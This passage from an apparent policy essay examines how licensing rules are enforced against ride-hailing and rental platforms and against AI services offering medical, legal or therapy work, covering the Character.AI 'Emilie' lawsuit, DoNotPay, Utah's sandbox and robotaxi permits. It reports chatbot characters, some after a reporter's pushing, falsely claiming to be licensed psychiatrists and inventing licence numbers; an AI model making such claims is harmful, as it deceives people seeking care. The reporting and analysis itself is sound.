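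Slovakia enforced its rules less evenly. In March 2018 a court found that Uber was breaking the law that applied to taxi companies, and Uber withdrew. Taxi drivers then brought a similar case against Bolt and lost, because the court didn't accept that the two companies were comparable, so Bolt kept operating. A new law settled the matter in November 2018, and Uber was back in Bratislava by the spring of 2019. The legislature passed that law after Uber had obeyed the court and left, which counts against the claim that officials act only when somebody is defying them.

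Denmark went further than Hungary by requiring fare meters, video cameras and seat sensors in its 2017 taxi law. Uber said it couldn't operate under those rules and closed its Danish service that April, when it had about 2,000 drivers and 300,000 users there. Seat sensors make it harder to carry passengers without recording the fare, which helps the tax authorities, but they do little for a passenger whose trip an app has already logged. Uber has since returned to Denmark as well, through the taxi firm Dantaxi.

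Makó and colleagues also draw on the political scientist Kathleen Thelen's comparison of Uber's reception in three countries. In the United States, Uber allied with its customers and won over politicians. In Germany, taxi firms quickly formed a coalition with public transport companies and unions, and acted before Uber had many loyal passengers. In Sweden, the argument was mainly about tax. Timing seems to have mattered a great deal, as Pollman and Barry's account of companies that grow "too big to ban" would predict.

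Austin's council also held firm, but the state legislature overruled it a year later. While Uber and Lyft were away, most of their former passengers found a lawful alternative. In a survey led by Robert Hampshire of the University of Michigan, about 42 percent had moved to another app and about 45 percent had gone back to driving their own cars. Others joined Arcade City, a Facebook group with tens of thousands of members where people arranged rides directly with unvetted drivers. Police ran stings and impounded cars. The group was much smaller than Uber had been, but its passengers had less protection than Uber's.

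### London's threat to take away a licence

In London, both Uber and its drivers needed private-hire licences. In September 2017, Transport for London refused to renew the company's licence. It criticised how Uber reported serious crimes, obtained drivers' medical certificates and criminal record checks, and explained Greyball, the program that hid cars from officials. Unlike Virginia's officials, Transport for London didn't back down, although more than 800,000 people signed a petition to save the service.

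Uber could keep operating while it appealed. By the time a magistrate heard the case in June 2018, the company accepted that the authority had been right to refuse the licence at the time. Uber had since appointed independent directors to its British board, limited drivers' hours and begun reporting serious incidents directly to the police. The magistrate gave it a licence for 15 months instead of the usual five years.

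The authority refused renewal again in November 2019. A flaw in Uber's system had allowed people to put their own photographs on other drivers' accounts, and people other than the booked driver had driven at least 14,000 trips. These trips were uninsured, and some of the drivers had no licence. Uber tightened its identity checks, won another appeal in September 2020 and received an 18-month licence.

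London never took Uber off the road, even for a day, but for breaking the rules Uber risked losing its permission to serve about 3.5 million customers in one of its largest markets. Even a modest chance of that loss outweighs any fine a city has imposed on the company. Because its licences were short, Uber also had to show every year or two that its conduct had improved, or lose the market.

### Thailand's moving deadline

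Thailand's regulators have the same power but have found it harder to use. A Thai driver who carries passengers through an app needs a public driving licence, which involves a criminal record check, and must register the vehicle for hire. Platforms need official certification. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency and Department of Land Transport released guidelines* (2026), officials had already postponed the platforms' obligations until 31 March 2026, but not the drivers'.

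Bolt first cut its commission for drivers who obtained a licence, and said that more than 36,000 did so in 2025 (Thailand4's *Bolt Drives Strong Compliance Across Thailand's Ride-Hailing Sector Through 'Booster Week' Initiative* (2026)). According to The Nation, it had also blocked 40,000 accounts by April 2026. The company complained that registration was easier in Malaysia and Singapore, and pointed out that its drivers worked through several apps. A driver removed from one app can therefore switch to another.

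In April 2026 a driver using another person's identity attacked a girl, who was hurt when she jumped from the vehicle to escape. Thairath Online (2026) reported that the Department of Land Transport threatened not to renew Bolt's certificate, which was due to expire the next month. The department complained that violations on the platform had shown no sign of falling over four months, according to Thai PBS World. It called these borrowed identities "ghost accounts". A register of licensed drivers is little use against them unless the app also checks the driver's face, as Uber had learned in London.

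In June the Transport Ministry told all platforms to stop accepting unlicensed drivers at once and to remove existing drivers who did not get a licence within three months. Platforms that did not comply might not have their licences renewed. The Nation's *Ride-hailing apps given three months to remove illegal drivers* (2026) adds that the ministry was responding to complaints from taxi groups, and that the order covered eight certified platforms. Covering them all addresses the problem of drivers switching apps, at least among companies that want to stay certified.

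The deadline slipped from August to 30 September, but drivers responded. From January to June 2026 the government issued an average of 2,915 new public licences a month for cars and 2,271 for motorcycles. In July and August, after the government and the platforms signed an agreement, the monthly averages rose to 8,499 and 8,072, according to bangkokbiznews (2026). Bolt temporarily closed its service to correct its driver records, and the department opened part of its building to register the company's drivers, according to RYT9 (2026).

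These figures count the people who became licensed, but not the unlicensed drivers who gave up, borrowed an account or kept working. Since 1 October, each platform has had a score that starts at 100 points and that officials review every three months. Violations can lead to a warning, a suspension or the loss of certification, according to Siripanjana (2026). Officials may find these graduated penalties easier to impose than closing a service that millions of people rely on, which they had threatened several times but not done.

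### China's monthly count

China measures unlicensed ride-hailing better than any other country. National rules dating from 2016 require a permit for each platform, a transport certificate for each car and a driver's certificate for each driver. Platforms send their order records to a government system, which can match the driver and the car against the licences on file. The Ministry of Transport uses these matches to publish an order compliance rate, the share of orders in which both the driver and the car are licensed.

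In September 2026 the ride-hailing regulatory information exchange system received 981 million orders, and 26 of 36 major cities had rates above 80 percent. Shenzhen, Xiamen and Hangzhou ranked highest and Beijing lowest, according to 王's *网约车监管信息交互系统9月份共收到订单信息9.81亿单* (2026). The system received 1.029 billion orders in October, according to 东方财富网's *网约车监管信息交互系统10月份共收到订单信息10.29亿单* (2026).

The earlier counts in the table come from Jiemian's *China logs 904 million ride-hailing orders in November* and from GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Transport* (2026) for March and *Ministry of Transportation* (2026) for May.

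| Month | Licensed platforms | Orders | Major cities above 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 394 | 904 million | 28 |
| March 2026 | 397 | 964 million | 27 |
| May 2026 | 400 | 977 million | 27 |
| September 2026 | 402 | 981 million | 26 |

The slight fall from 28 cities to 26 is probably not a real decline, since cities near the 80 percent line keep crossing it. Lhasa was above it in March and below it in May, while Urumqi did the opposite. But there has been no progress either. Xi'an, Harbin, Shenyang and Beijing were the bottom four, in the same order, in March, May and September. Even in a city above the line, nearly one order in five may be unlicensed.

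The ranking of companies is equally stable. Didi came ninth of the ten largest platforms in all three months, and Huaxiaozhu, Didi's cheaper app, came last. Yet Didi has more than 70 percent of the market, according to Caixin's *China’s Ride-Hailing Industry Feels the Squeeze as Market Faces Overload* (2025). Carmakers back several higher-ranked platforms, including Ruqi, Xiangdao and T3, and can supply them with cars that already have certificates. Didi grew by signing up people with their own cars.

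Aggregators such as the mapping app Amap list cars from many ride-hailing companies and pass each booking to one of them. A passenger may therefore not know which company is responsible for checking the driver, and a small company with poor compliance can find customers without building a brand. Aggregators handled 324 million orders in September, a third of the total.

### Why Chinese cities differ under one national rule

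The national rules let cities decide who qualifies. Beijing and Shanghai chose to require drivers to be registered local residents, a status most migrants from other provinces can't easily get, and cars to have local number plates, which Beijing rations by lottery. Much of the available workforce there can't get a licence, and both cities have low compliance rates.

Entry rules can't be the whole explanation, though. Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Hangzhou also ration number plates, with exceptions for electric cars, and they rank near the top. Harbin and Shenyang don't ration plates and rank near the bottom.

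Local enforcement probably explains part of the remaining gap. Each month the ministry names the cities whose rates rose or fell most, and some cities' rates swing quickly in both directions. Hohhot had the largest rise in March, one of the three largest falls in May (3.3 percent) and the largest rise in September. Xi'an was among the most improved cities in November 2025 and fell by 6.0 percent in September 2026. Licensing conditions don't change that fast, but a campaign of roadside checks can start or stop within weeks. Seasonal work and tourism could also cause some of these swings by bringing in temporary drivers.

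The national rules set modest fines. Drivers face ¥3,000 to ¥10,000 for using a car without a transport certificate and ¥200 to ¥2,000 for driving without a driver's certificate. Caixin puts drivers' average earnings in 2024 at ¥27 an hour, so the fine for the car alone equals between 111 and 370 hours of work, which would hurt a driver who expected to pay it. A platform pays ¥5,000 to ¥10,000 for a violation and up to ¥30,000 in serious cases. If it keeps ¥3 from each order (an assumed figure), a ¥10,000 fine equals its earnings from about 3,300 orders. The platform can treat such fines as a business expense unless officials penalise more than about one unlicensed order in 3,300.

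Officials could penalise nearly all violations, because the order records are already in the government's system. China therefore shows that detecting violations isn't enough. Its platforms must by law use licensed drivers and cars, and officials can check afterwards whether they did, but nothing blocks a booking with an unlicensed driver or car. The state has the power to act against Didi, and kept its app out of app stores for 18 months from July 2021 during a cybersecurity review. Officials may be reluctant to use that power to enforce licensing because many drivers would lose their work and passengers would be left waiting.

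China doesn't seem to lack licensed drivers overall. Caixin reports that the number of licensed drivers and vehicles grew by about 18 percent in the year to October 2024, and that hourly earnings fell by 12.9 percent in 2024. Like the licensed firm in the two-firm example, these drivers compete with unlicensed ones who have avoided the cost of a certificate. Caixin also notes that the ministry changed its counting method in 2025, which made that year's fall in orders look far larger than it was, so older figures aren't a safe guide to the trend.

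### What the successful cases had in common

The supply of unlicensed providers fell when platforms had to refuse them and stood to lose more than they earned by letting them in. Customers did not drive them out in any of these places. San Francisco's hosts ignored the registration rule until Airbnb had to apply it, and Thai drivers queued for licences once the apps were about to drop them. London and Thailand got results by threatening the platform's own permission to operate, which works only on a company that has or wants permission. Hungary's threat to block the app had a similar effect on a company that had no permission.

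Automatic checks matter most where there are many small providers. New York's system can test every booking at almost no cost, and Japan's numbering rule let platforms clear unlicensed listings from their sites within days. Hungary didn't need automatic checks to remove Uber because it had only one company to deal with. These checks also need a reliable register. If approvals are slow, as they were in New York, the check removes lawful providers too. If people can use someone else's identity, as in London and Thailand, unlicensed drivers can pass it.

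How much customers lose when unlicensed providers are removed depends largely on the terms of the licence. Travellers in Japan had fewer short lets to choose from for a summer, but most of the choice returned because hosts could qualify for a licence. Passengers in Budapest could still book rides by app but paid the official taxi fare. Visitors to New York lost most short lets for good, and some now pay more for a hotel, although the law alone probably doesn't explain the whole rise in prices. Beijing has kept its rides by tolerating drivers whom its own rules exclude. If it enforced those rules as New York does, passengers would wait longer, and many of the drivers removed would be people whose only fault was being registered in another province.

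## AI services offered where the law requires a licensed person or a permit

The unlicensed drivers Beijing tolerates could get licences if the city dropped its residence rule. But American states grant medical and law licences to people, so a chatbot can't get one by meeting the usual conditions. A company whose AI does work that requires a licence can put a licensed person in charge of it or ask the state for an exception, and some have done so. Others have kept operating, as Uber and Airbnb did, arguing that the law doesn't cover what they sell.

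### A psychiatrist called Emilie

Character.AI is a website and app where people chat with invented characters. Users have created more than 18 million characters, and the company's language model writes the characters' replies. In spring 2026 an investigator from Pennsylvania's Department of State opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". Many characters came up, and he chose one called Emilie, which the site described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

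The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes what followed. The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether Emilie could assess if medication would help, it answered that this was within its remit as a doctor. It claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration with the British medical regulator. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave a licence number, PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

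By 17 April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. That figure doesn't show how many users thought they were consulting a doctor, and some were surely playing along.

Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026 under the state's Medical Practice Act, a licensing law that TechTarget notes is decades older than any law on chatbots. The act lets the board ask a court to stop unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was hurt. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, the state wants a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues. A 12-member task force had been looking for such bots since February, and the state had opened a hotline and a form for complaints about them.

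Character Technologies says that its characters are fictional and that a prominent disclaimer accompanies every chat. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that a user who knows a conversation is fiction can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. That would be a strong defence against a suit for damages over bad advice, but it is weaker against a licensing law, which forbids unlicensed people even to offer medical services, whether or not anyone relies on the offer. Emilie's answers also contradicted the disclaimer, and a cautious patient trying to find out which to believe would ask directly about a licence.

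An expert quoted by TechTarget expects the company also to cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal protection that Airbnb claimed in San Francisco. A user invented Emilie, which helps the company, but the company's own model produced the false licence number, which is harder to treat as something a user posted.

### The same test on other sites

The news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the investigator's test about a month after Pennsylvania sued. It described invented symptoms to ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots and asked for a diagnosis (White, 2026, *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors*). Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same conditions.

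Where a site had no suitable character, the reporter created one by writing a description. Replika's character at first said it couldn't give medical advice and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. The character gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. The test therefore shows what these sites will produce for someone who pushes, but not how often ordinary users get a false licence number or believe one.

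Customers had not rejected the fake doctors. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" had more than 37,000 "connectors" and more than 1,300 followers. Anyone can look up a Pennsylvania doctor on the state's public register, but few people do such checks, as Farronato and colleagues found with home repairs. Many people on role-playing sites want the character to stay in its role, so a site whose doctors keep admitting they are software gives those users a slightly worse product, much as a New York garage that fails cars disappoints their owners.

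People who want a straight answer about symptoms can get a better one free from the big assistants, which have far more users than the role-playing sites. But the assistants haven't driven out the fake doctors, because the sites mostly sell company and make-believe and don't depend on customers who want medical advice. The five sites also kept producing false numbers after the widely reported suit against their competitor. They may have thought a second suit unlikely, or they may not have tested their own characters.

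### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It still had users, with state officials citing more than 20 million a month.

The families' lawsuits probably did the company more damage than the suit about Emilie. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that the company had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as, among other things, a licensed psychotherapist, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). A federal judge let the case go ahead in May 2025, and the company settled it and several similar ones in early 2026. In its bankruptcy application, the company cited high costs and possible legal liabilities.

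This fits the limit on Kang's argument about private lawsuits. Politicians have reason to avoid angering twenty million users, but those users' enthusiasm didn't help the company against a bereaved parent with a right to sue. OpenAI now faces private claims about medical advice too. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* reports a suit claiming that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers a separate California case, in which a pastor alleges that inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

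Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general told the court what they would want from any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists their conditions, which include removing characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys. The states had tried and failed to reach an agreement with the company before the filing. They also pointed out that its voluntary limits on chats with under-18s could disappear under a new owner.

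The standard contract the company then drew up for buyers of the app contained none of the states' nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The contract also excluded investigations by attorneys general from the problems that count as a serious change in what the buyer is getting. Protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the judge's order approving the sale.

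A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the auction for the Character.ai app, its brand and its AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Character.ai disclosed, on the judge's order, that the investment firm Octave Advisors is behind the buyer, and 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale (Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The buyer plans to keep the platform running and has promised to maintain its safety standards, and under-18s' accounts will not transfer. The judge will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

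Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company, but federal law lets governments keep enforcing their regulatory powers. Pennsylvania can therefore pursue its case, though no ruling on the injunction seems to be public. If the sale goes through, the new owner will acquire a platform on which anyone can create another Emilie, and the state may have to start its case again.

### The states that ban AI therapy

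*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey by the maker of a wellbeing app, counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. The lists differ partly because of what counts as a ban. Utah regulates mental-health chatbots without prohibiting them, and Tennessee's law is aimed at AI that its makers present as a qualified mental health professional.

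Many more states regulate what chatbots may claim. By September 2026, twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots, which talk to people as a friend or partner would. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists bans on misrepresenting licensed professional services among the laws' common themes.

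Illinois, which has one of the strictest laws, has reserved therapy for licensed professionals since August 2025. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, if the patient agrees, for tasks such as keeping notes. The AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with patients or make treatment decisions by itself. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice, California Lawmakers Try to Set* (Ibarra, 2026) reported in September on a California bill for which Senator Steve Padilla described a similar aim.

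Illinois's professional regulator can fine an offender up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. Whether leaving the state would be cheaper than staying depends on what counts as one violation, which the act doesn't define. The table uses a hypothetical AI therapy app that earns $120 a year from each of 10,000 people in Illinois, or $1.2 million a year, and treats the whole sum as the gain from ignoring the ban.

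| What counts as one violation | Largest possible fine for a year | Chance of paying it above which leaving is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Running the service | $10,000 | None, since even a certain fine is under 1 percent of the gain |
| Treating one user | $100 million | 1.2 percent |
| Each weekly conversation | $5.2 billion | 0.02 percent |

The regulator would set real fines far below the larger amounts, which a small company couldn't pay anyway. But an app's managers can't rule out the second reading, and the regulator could prove every count from their server logs. New York's Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would instead set a penalty of up to $15,000 a day for chatbot operators that break its rules on professional services. The maximum is about $5.5 million a year, however many users the chatbot has. That would deter the app in the example if the chance of paying were above 22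 percent, while a company earning $50 million from New Yorkers could treat it as an expense. Dechert adds that operators could not escape liability by telling users they are talking to a machine, a defence close to the one Character Technologies has used.

No fine under the Illinois act seems to have been made public, but some companies changed course anyway. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an AI therapy app, had blocked users in Illinois. People there who tried to download it saw a message asking them to email their legislators about "misguided legislation". Uber had made similar appeals to its customers in Virginia. Another app, Earkick, stopped describing its chatbot as a counsellor and began calling it a chatbot for self care. If the conversations stayed the same, the only change for users was the removal of a misleading label, which still helps them decide how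 far to trust the chatbot.

General assistants such as ChatGPT stayed available in Illinois because their makers don't sell them as therapy, although many people use them that way. Illinois may therefore have removed the apps whose makers thought most about mental health and left people with general-purpose products. Short-term rental hosts in New York City similarly moved to Craigslist, where the check on bookings doesn't apply.

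### Robot lawyers

DoNotPay, a company that began with a chatbot for contesting parking tickets, called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, announced that its AI would coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. State bar officials warned him that this could be a crime, and one mentioned six months in jail. He cancelled the plan within days.

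In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, challenged DoNotPay's promises that customers could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents in no time. The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check the quality of its output. DoNotPay settled without admitting wrongdoing. The final order of February 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars it from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

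The payment was small, equal to about 5,400 two-month subscriptions at $36 each. The ban on unproven claims probably matters more, because "robot lawyer" was the company's main selling point. The order doesn't address licensing, so a company with good test results could advertise a robot lawyer without breaching it and still face prosecution in a state that reserves legal advice for lawyers.

MillerKing, a small Chicago law firm, also tried to stop DoNotPay by suing it for competing as a lawyer without a licence. In November 2023 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because the firm hadn't shown that it had lost a client or any business. Many of DoNotPay's customers were contesting a parking fine or cancelling a subscription and would never have hired a firm like MillerKing, so the firm may not have suffered the losses that Edelman's account of competition would lead one to expect. A licensed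 competitor may therefore have a motive to stop an unlicensed AI service but be unable to prove the injury required for a court to hear its case.

In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago, claiming among other things that the company had practised law without a licence. A woman had settled a disability claim against the insurer with a lawyer's help. According to Nippon Life, she later showed ChatGPT her lawyer's correspondence, dismissed the lawyer and tried to reopen the case with dozens of filings that ChatGPT had helped to write. The insurer asked for $300,000 for the cost of answering them and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit.

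The woman was the customer, and she may have been content with the service. The insurer and the court bore the cost of the filings. OpenAI's usage policy already forbids using its products for tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. This makes users responsible for the licence, much as the early platforms' terms left compliance to drivers and hosts. San Francisco got hosts to comply only when it made Airbnb check. OpenAI could in principle check too, since its model processes every request, but a student asking about contract law and a litigant asking about her own contract may type nearly the same words.

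State attorneys general are increasingly using old licensing and consumer laws against AI sold as a replacement for professionals, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). They generally don't object when a licensed lawyer or doctor uses AI as an assistant.

### Companies that asked first

Utah has a state office that can relax particular rules for a company for a limited time while officials watch the results. In January 2026 the office let Doctronic, an AI health company, renew prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one. The AI may renew about 190 common medicines that a doctor has already prescribed, for $4 each. It may not renew painkillers that carry a risk of abuse, drugs for attention disorders or injections. The company took out malpractice insurance covering the AI's decisions, which settles who pays if a renewal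 harms somebody. A second company, Legion Health, later got permission to renew a short list of psychiatric drugs.

In Utah, doctors review Doctronic's first 250 prescription renewals in each class of medicine before the AI may handle that class alone, and it must still refer uncertain cases to a doctor. State officials see the service's actual decisions, and a doctor is there to catch bad ones, whereas California granted Uber's permit based on checks the company promised to make.

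The doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals would almost certainly see several dangerous mistakes if the AI made one in every 20. If it made one in every 1,000, there would be a 78 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 250) that they saw none. This makes renewals a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. But the review is unlikely to catch rare disasters, so officials need to keep sampling decisions after the first 250.

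In 2025, England's regulator of solicitors approved Garfield AI, a law firm built around AI. It helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, and its first letter costs £2. The client has to approve each step, and the system may not propose case law, because language models tend to invent it. Named solicitors answer to the regulator for what the firm does. Conventional firms had mostly not offered this service, because a debt of a few hundred pounds is rarely worth a solicitor's time.

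Seeking regulatory approval can also fail. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that about 1.5 million people had used, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the Food and Drug Administration's requirements, and said the agency had not worked out how to handle newer language models. Competitors that called themselves wellness apps avoided those costs. Edelman would see a company put at a disadvantage by trying to comply, while Koopman and colleagues would see an approval process that kept out a careful company.

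### Robotaxi permits in California

Driverless taxis have no driver to license, so California licenses the company, which needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test and then run the cars, and from the Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates Uber, to carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour.

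On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars weren't safe. It also said the company had misrepresented them, because officials had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars across the country two days later.

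The fines that followed were small, about $2.1 million in total. Cruise paid $112,500 to the state commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors, which had put some $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The suspension wasn't the only cause, since money had been tight and competition strong, but it took away revenue and public trust in a way the fines could not.

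Waymo took longer to get its permits. It got permission to test without a driver in 2018, then to carry passengers with a driver in the car, and only in 2023 to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. In late 2025 the state approved a much larger territory, including most of the Bay Area and a stretch of Southern California down to San Diego. The permit requirements don't seem to have kept a working technology off the road, though they may well have slowed it down.

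Tesla has acted more like Uber, but within the law. In early 2026 it had a California permit to test self-driving cars with a human at the wheel and an ordinary charter-party permit, the kind limousine firms use, but neither of the permits for driverless passenger service. Since July 2025 it has offered rides in the Bay Area with an employee in the driver's seat, using software that it classes as driver assistance, while promoting the service under the same brand as its robotaxis. It began its driverless service in Texas, which required no permit at the time.

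Tesla also changed its advertising when its licences were threatened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had argued since 2022 that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misled buyers into thinking the cars drove themselves. In December 2025 a judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. Officials gave the company time to comply, and by February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars there.

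Robotaxis are also easier to police than chatbots. They are large, they carry the company's name, and a crash leaves a police report. Emilie's successors do their harm in private conversations, and the user may never realise they were harmed.

### The case for unlicensed help

Many people who ask a chatbot for advice have no professional to ask. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. More than 120 million Americans live in areas the federal government classes as short of mental health professionals. For people who can't get professional help, an unlicensed chatbot should be compared with no help at all, so even a mediocre one may do a lot of good.

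There is some evidence that a chatbot can provide effective therapy. In 2025 a team at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot it had built, with 210 adults. After four weeks, participants with depression who used it reported that their symptoms had fallen by about 51 percent on average, a much larger improvement than among those on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations and stepped in when a message looked dangerous. The trial is a good argument against banning all AI therapy, but it gives little support for allowing therapy from chatbot characters that any user can create in a few minutes.

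The argument from access also doesn't justify letting a chatbot lie about its licence. A poor patient gains nothing from a false licence number, so a law against false claims doesn't hurt that patient. Pennsylvania's complaint rests mainly on what Emilie claimed to be. The Illinois law goes further by restricting what an AI may do even if it is honest about being one, and that restriction could hurt people who have no therapist.

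Defenders also say that general information isn't professional practice. Anybody may publish a book on depression or a guide to writing a will, because the author isn't advising a particular reader. Software made this distinction harder to apply long before chatbots. In January 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms from the user's answers, as the unauthorised practice of law. Within months the Texas legislature exempted such software as long as it carried a clear notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban. Kang could cite this as a rule that improved after somebody broke it. The exemption also shows that lawmakers can treat a disclaimer as enough, which Character Technologies would like the court in Pennsylvania to do. But the program only filled in forms and couldn't claim to be a licensed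 lawyer, as a chatbot can.

Developers also argue that limits on what chatbots say unconstitutionally restrict speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The judge in the Garcia case doubted that the First Amendment protects chatbots' output, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*. But this was an early ruling in a case that later settled, so it does little to resolve the question.

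Courts have started to decide how far states can regulate advice given by people. Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who weren't lawyers to give free advice to people sued over debts. A federal judge protected the scheme on free-speech grounds in 2022, but in 2025 an appeals court ruled that the judge had applied too strict a test to the state's licensing law and sent the case back. In March 2026 the Supreme Court sided with a Colorado counsellor who objected to the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, treating her conversations with clients as speech. That ban applied only when counsellors expressed certain views, whereas a rule that only licensed people may offer therapy applies whatever they say. A law against falsely claiming to hold a licence is easier to defend than either, since the First Amendment gives little protection to commercial claims that mislead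 customers.

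## Licensing and penalties for AI developers

The First Amendment probably wouldn't stop the US government from requiring a licence for an AI model itself. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the amendment may give a model's algorithms or outputs some protection but doesn't rule out regulation. A model licence would be much broader than a doctor's, because the developer would need permission whatever people later used the model for. According to the paper, an agency would also need legal authority to issue such licences, and the government would have to define clearly when developers gain a legal interest in their models.

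### The 2023 proposal

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal. Uber's Travis Kalanick had said that anyone who asked for permission would never get it, but these two companies, among the largest in a new industry, were asking the government to require it.

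Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, opposed licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). His agency issued more than three million licences to use radio spectrum. In his experience, licences came to protect the companies that held them, whose market power turned into political power. People without licences broadcast anyway, and his staff once shut down a pirate station in a Brooklyn attic that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter. He expected people to build "pirate AI" on free models, and preferred an agency that set standards for all AI.

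Spectrum licensing is an imperfect comparison. The commission has to limit the number of radio stations because two on the same frequency interfere with each other. AI models don't interfere in this way, so a licence could screen developers, as a background check screens drivers, without limiting their number as taxi medallions do. It would still favour large companies if the tests were expensive.

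In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that malicious developers would ignore a licensing requirement, so officials would have to monitor data centres to enforce it. Monitoring gets harder as training gets cheaper, and the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Kapoor and Narayanan think licensing would delay malicious developers by a few years at most, while leaving thousands of apps dependent on a few companies' models and exposed to the same flaws.

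The objection that a licence would keep competitors out and the objection that developers could ignore it weaken each other. If anybody can train a powerful model cheaply without a licence, the licence can't do much to keep competitors out. Both objections could be partly true if the licence stopped law-abiding start-ups but not criminals. Training also gets cheaper only for a fixed level of ability, and only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models at any time. A licence limited to those models could be enforceable even as older abilities spread. Delaying the spread of a new ability by a few years would be valuable if people used the time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that a new model could find.

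Drug regulators test a defined product. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, an expert on drug regulation, argues that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is hard to define as a product, and that its possible harms are too uncertain for a simple version of drug-style approval (Carpenter 2024).

### Approval without a licensing law in the United States

Congress has not passed a licensing law, but in 2026 the federal government began deciding when some models could be released. President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked developers to submit new models for review 30 days before release, but stated that it did not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which took both models off the public market. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley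 backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns about the models.

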